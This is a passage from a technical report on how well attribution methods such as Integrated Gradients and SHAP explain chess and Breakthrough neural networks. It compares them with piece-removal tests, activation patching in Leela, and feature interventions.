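Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods pick up the familiar pattern of a queen near the king but miss the subtler rules that make the pawns essential. The failure could lie in the network or in the attributions. If the network ignores the pawns, their low attributions are correct. If removing either pawn changes the network's output from mate to no mate, the network has learned the rule and the attributions fail to show it.

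Running the classifier on the two boards would show which explanation is correct. The second is more likely, because ablation's average correlation of 0.95 shows that the network's output usually changes when an essential piece is removed.

A good score on the checkmate benchmark is encouraging for IG, but it doesn't carry over to networks that predict win probabilities. A program can list the pieces essential to a checkmate because checkmate depends only on the rules and the current board. A value of −0.23 is a forecast of how a game will go, and no program can list the pieces that justify it.

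Mücke and Pfahler point out that other labels would work in the same way, such as which player has more material or controls more squares. Material would be the most useful label for the chess evaluators in this report. If a network learned to output the exact material balance, the correct sign and size of each piece's share would be known in advance, so a test could check those as well as which squares receive attribution.

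### Removing pieces in Breakthrough

Pálsson and Björnsson tested attributions of a real value output in Breakthrough, a board game simpler than chess, with only one kind of piece. A piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures diagonally. The first player to reach the far row wins, so there are no draws. Removing a piece nearly always leaves a legal position, which avoids the problem of exposed kings in chess.

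An AlphaZero-style network was trained on 630,000 games of self-play on a board with five columns and six rows. Its input has one plane for each player's pieces and one for the colour of the player to move. Each piece therefore has a single entry, and IG's attributions to those entries are already piece attributions.

The main test used 10,000 positions from self-play. The program played each one to the end, first unchanged and then without the piece of the player to move that each method ranked most important. It then did the same without the least important piece. If a method ranks pieces well, removing the top piece should greatly reduce that player's wins, and removing the bottom piece should reduce them little or not at all. The table shows how often the player to move won in positions that the network evaluated as level and in those it evaluated as almost won. Shapley value sampling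 estimates SHAP by adding the pieces in random orders.

| Method | Level: top piece removed | Level: bottom piece removed | Almost won: top piece removed | Almost won: bottom piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (removing one piece) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
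| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

IG finds pieces that matter. In level positions, the mover's win rate falls from 51% to 38% when it loses the piece IG ranks highest. Losing the piece Shapley sampling ranks highest has the same effect, while losing the piece the gradient ranks highest makes almost no difference.

IG is much worse at finding pieces that don't matter. In a level position, losing the piece it ranks lowest cuts wins to 43%, only five percentage points from the figure for the piece it ranks highest. For Shapley sampling the gap is 20 points, and players do better without the lowest-ranked piece than with it. Pálsson and Björnsson suggest that losing an unimportant piece may save a player from zugzwang, where any move makes the position worse. If the groups are about equally large, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the two methods' gaps differ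 by much more than chance would explain.

Occlusion does best at finding the top piece because it removes a single piece, as the test does. Ablation did best on checkmates for much the same reason. Two other tests ranked the methods differently. One started from slightly favourable positions and removed the pieces each method rated least important, one after another. The win rate held up longest under the rankings from Shapley sampling and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs on randomly altered boards. IG came in the middle, and occlusion and the gradient did notably worse than the rest.

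The last test used positions four half-moves before the win, with nothing removed, and measured how much importance each method assigned to the piece that eventually reached the far row. Shapley sampling and LIME again did best, the gradient-based methods did poorly, and occlusion came last. The ranking of attribution methods depends on the test, which a single ranking would not show.

Pálsson and Björnsson also trained a second model to predict each piece's attribution from simple facts, such as its row and whether another piece supports it. For IG, the row mattered more than six times as much as any other fact. This is reasonable, because advanced pieces win games in Breakthrough. But a crude rule that ranks pieces by how far forward they are might therefore pass some of these tests too. Similar tests in chess should include a simple control of this kind, such as ranking pieces by their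 textbook values.

### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Good results on one network do not guarantee good results on another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved that complete and linear methods, such as IG and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including whether its output would change if a feature changed.

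The theorem applies when the class of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks, when the question concerns the model's behaviour near the input, and when the person answering it relies on the attribution alone. It is a worst-case result, meaning that the inference fails for some networks but may still work for a particular trained one. The theorem is therefore consistent with the Breakthrough results, where IG's ranking was informative.

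Two pieces are enough to show the difficulty on whole boards. Let a and b mark their presence, and let the evaluation be

f = (0.2 − c/2)(a + b) + cab

The number c sets how much the pieces depend on each other. With both on the board, f is 0.4 whatever c is. IG and SHAP each split the product's credit equally, so each piece always receives (0.2 − c/2) + c/2 = 0.2. The effect of removing one piece, however, can be almost anything:

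| c | Both pieces | One piece | Attribution of each piece | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | Falls by 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | Falls by 0.2 |
| −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | Rises by 0.2 |

A piece with an attribution of +0.2 can thus be either essential or harmful to the player's position.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. This is quick in chess. Removing each of the 30 pieces other than the kings from the starting position, and then each pair of them, takes 465 evaluations, which the 52-plane network of Czech and colleagues would complete in about 25 milliseconds. The results for pairs would show which pieces depend on each other, so a researcher could publish them alongside the attributions.

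### Changing one square inside the network

In transformers with one token per square, researchers can also intervene on a single square inside the network. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of the network's internal calculation, to find out which squares hold the information behind Leela's choice of move. The procedure is:

1. Take a puzzle that Leela solves, and alter one square or one piece so that Leela prefers a different move.
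2. Run the network on the altered position and store its activations, the internal numbers that it computes for each square at each layer.
3. Run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with the stored ones.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

They chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but little effect on a weaker version of the network, so that the difference would involve tactics and not something obvious. They also kept only the puzzles that Leela solves and the weaker network doesn't, which left 22,500 puzzles.

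In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one. The square that matters most is the altered square in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers, and g6, where Leela is about to move the knight, in the late layers.

This pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to the combined probability of all the others. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

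Jenner and colleagues also traced how the information travels. One of the network's 360 attention heads, the units that pass information between squares, often carries it from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. This connection is one number among about 1.5 million in the network's attention heads. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together.

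The team identified other heads that follow the moves of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether these heads compute the consequences of the third move, they blocked information leaving the move's target square, only in the heads for the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

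A piece attribution could give credit to the rook on d4, but not to the same rook on h4. Adding variables for absent pieces would not solve this, because a position with the rook already on h4 is different from one where the rook can get there after a sacrifice. Dividing credit among the current pieces cannot capture what the patching results measure.

Patching experiments also have limits as a check on attributions. The effects of patching don't add up to the evaluation, and they depend on which alteration the researchers chose. The puzzles are unusually tactical by design. The main experiments concern the choice of move, although Jenner and colleagues report in an appendix that the results also hold for the value.

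### Longer lines and overridden solutions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, while the seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The size of the effect depended on which moves shared a target square. It was strong when the fourth move, played by the opponent, recaptured on the third move's target square, and almost absent when the fifth move recaptured on the fourth's.

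When the opponent's replies went to squares that no other move used, patching those squares had no significant effect in any type of puzzle, yet a simple classifier could still partly predict the replies from the network's activations. The network can therefore contain information even when patching a single location has no measurable effect on its output. An attribution method that gives such a square no credit isn't necessarily wrong.

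Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, each of which the network gave about half the probability. Disturbing the square of the first move in one line made the network favour the other line, and disturbing the square of the third move often had the same effect. This suggests that the network weighs several lines at once. It also complicates any attribution map of the chosen move, since a piece can be important because it supports the alternative.

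A network may also find a solution and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would choose if the calculation ended after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

Look-ahead worked normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and the other tests from Jenner and colleagues gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set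 of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129.

These puzzles are a hard case for checking attributions against chess knowledge. A map that highlights the attacking pieces would match the correct solution and even what the middle layers compute, but it would poorly explain the quiet move that the network plays.

The choice of output also matters here. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the network chose.

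### From pieces to relations

Researchers have also searched these networks for features, patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, such as a fork or a pin. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from Maia-3, the version of Chessformer that predicts human moves. They labelled the first 20 in each layer instead of picking the clearest, and many matched familiar tactics. They could make sense of some features only after seeing which squares those features were active on. They describe this work as preliminary. Such labels also describe only when a feature is active, so an intervention is needed to find out what it does.

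*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports such interventions in the mating position from the start of this section. Black's knight on g7 stands between the rook on f7 and the pawn on h7, so the rook doesn't defend the pawn and the queen can safely capture it. One internal feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied that activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%.

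A piece attribution would have one number for the rook and one for the knight. It could show that the knight on g7 helps White, but not that it does so by blocking the rook. Removing the two pieces, separately and together, would show that they depend on each other, but not how. The feature identifies the relation and the square where it matters.

Changing the board and changing the network give similar results for the g2 pawn. Removing the pawn raises the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Leaving it on the board but switching off the feature that detects it raises the probability to 90.6%. This agreement is good evidence that removing the pawn reveals its real role in the network, and that the increase isn't caused by the board being unfamiliar.

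The reason for the pawn's influence is less certain. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and the researchers suggest that the network is more likely to leave the queen there when it is protected. Switching off the pawn's feature did weaken a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But when they suppressed that later feature itself, the mating move gained only 3.62 percentage points, a small part of the rise of more than 60 points. Most of the pawn's influence must therefore pass through other parts of the network.

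This position would make a good test for Integrated Gradients because the g2 pawn's effect is large, two independent interventions both show it, and a chess player would not guess it. If the pawn's attribution for the mating move were small, the cause could be either its interactions with other pieces or the network's response to half-present pieces. Evaluating boards with different combinations of whole pieces would show which.
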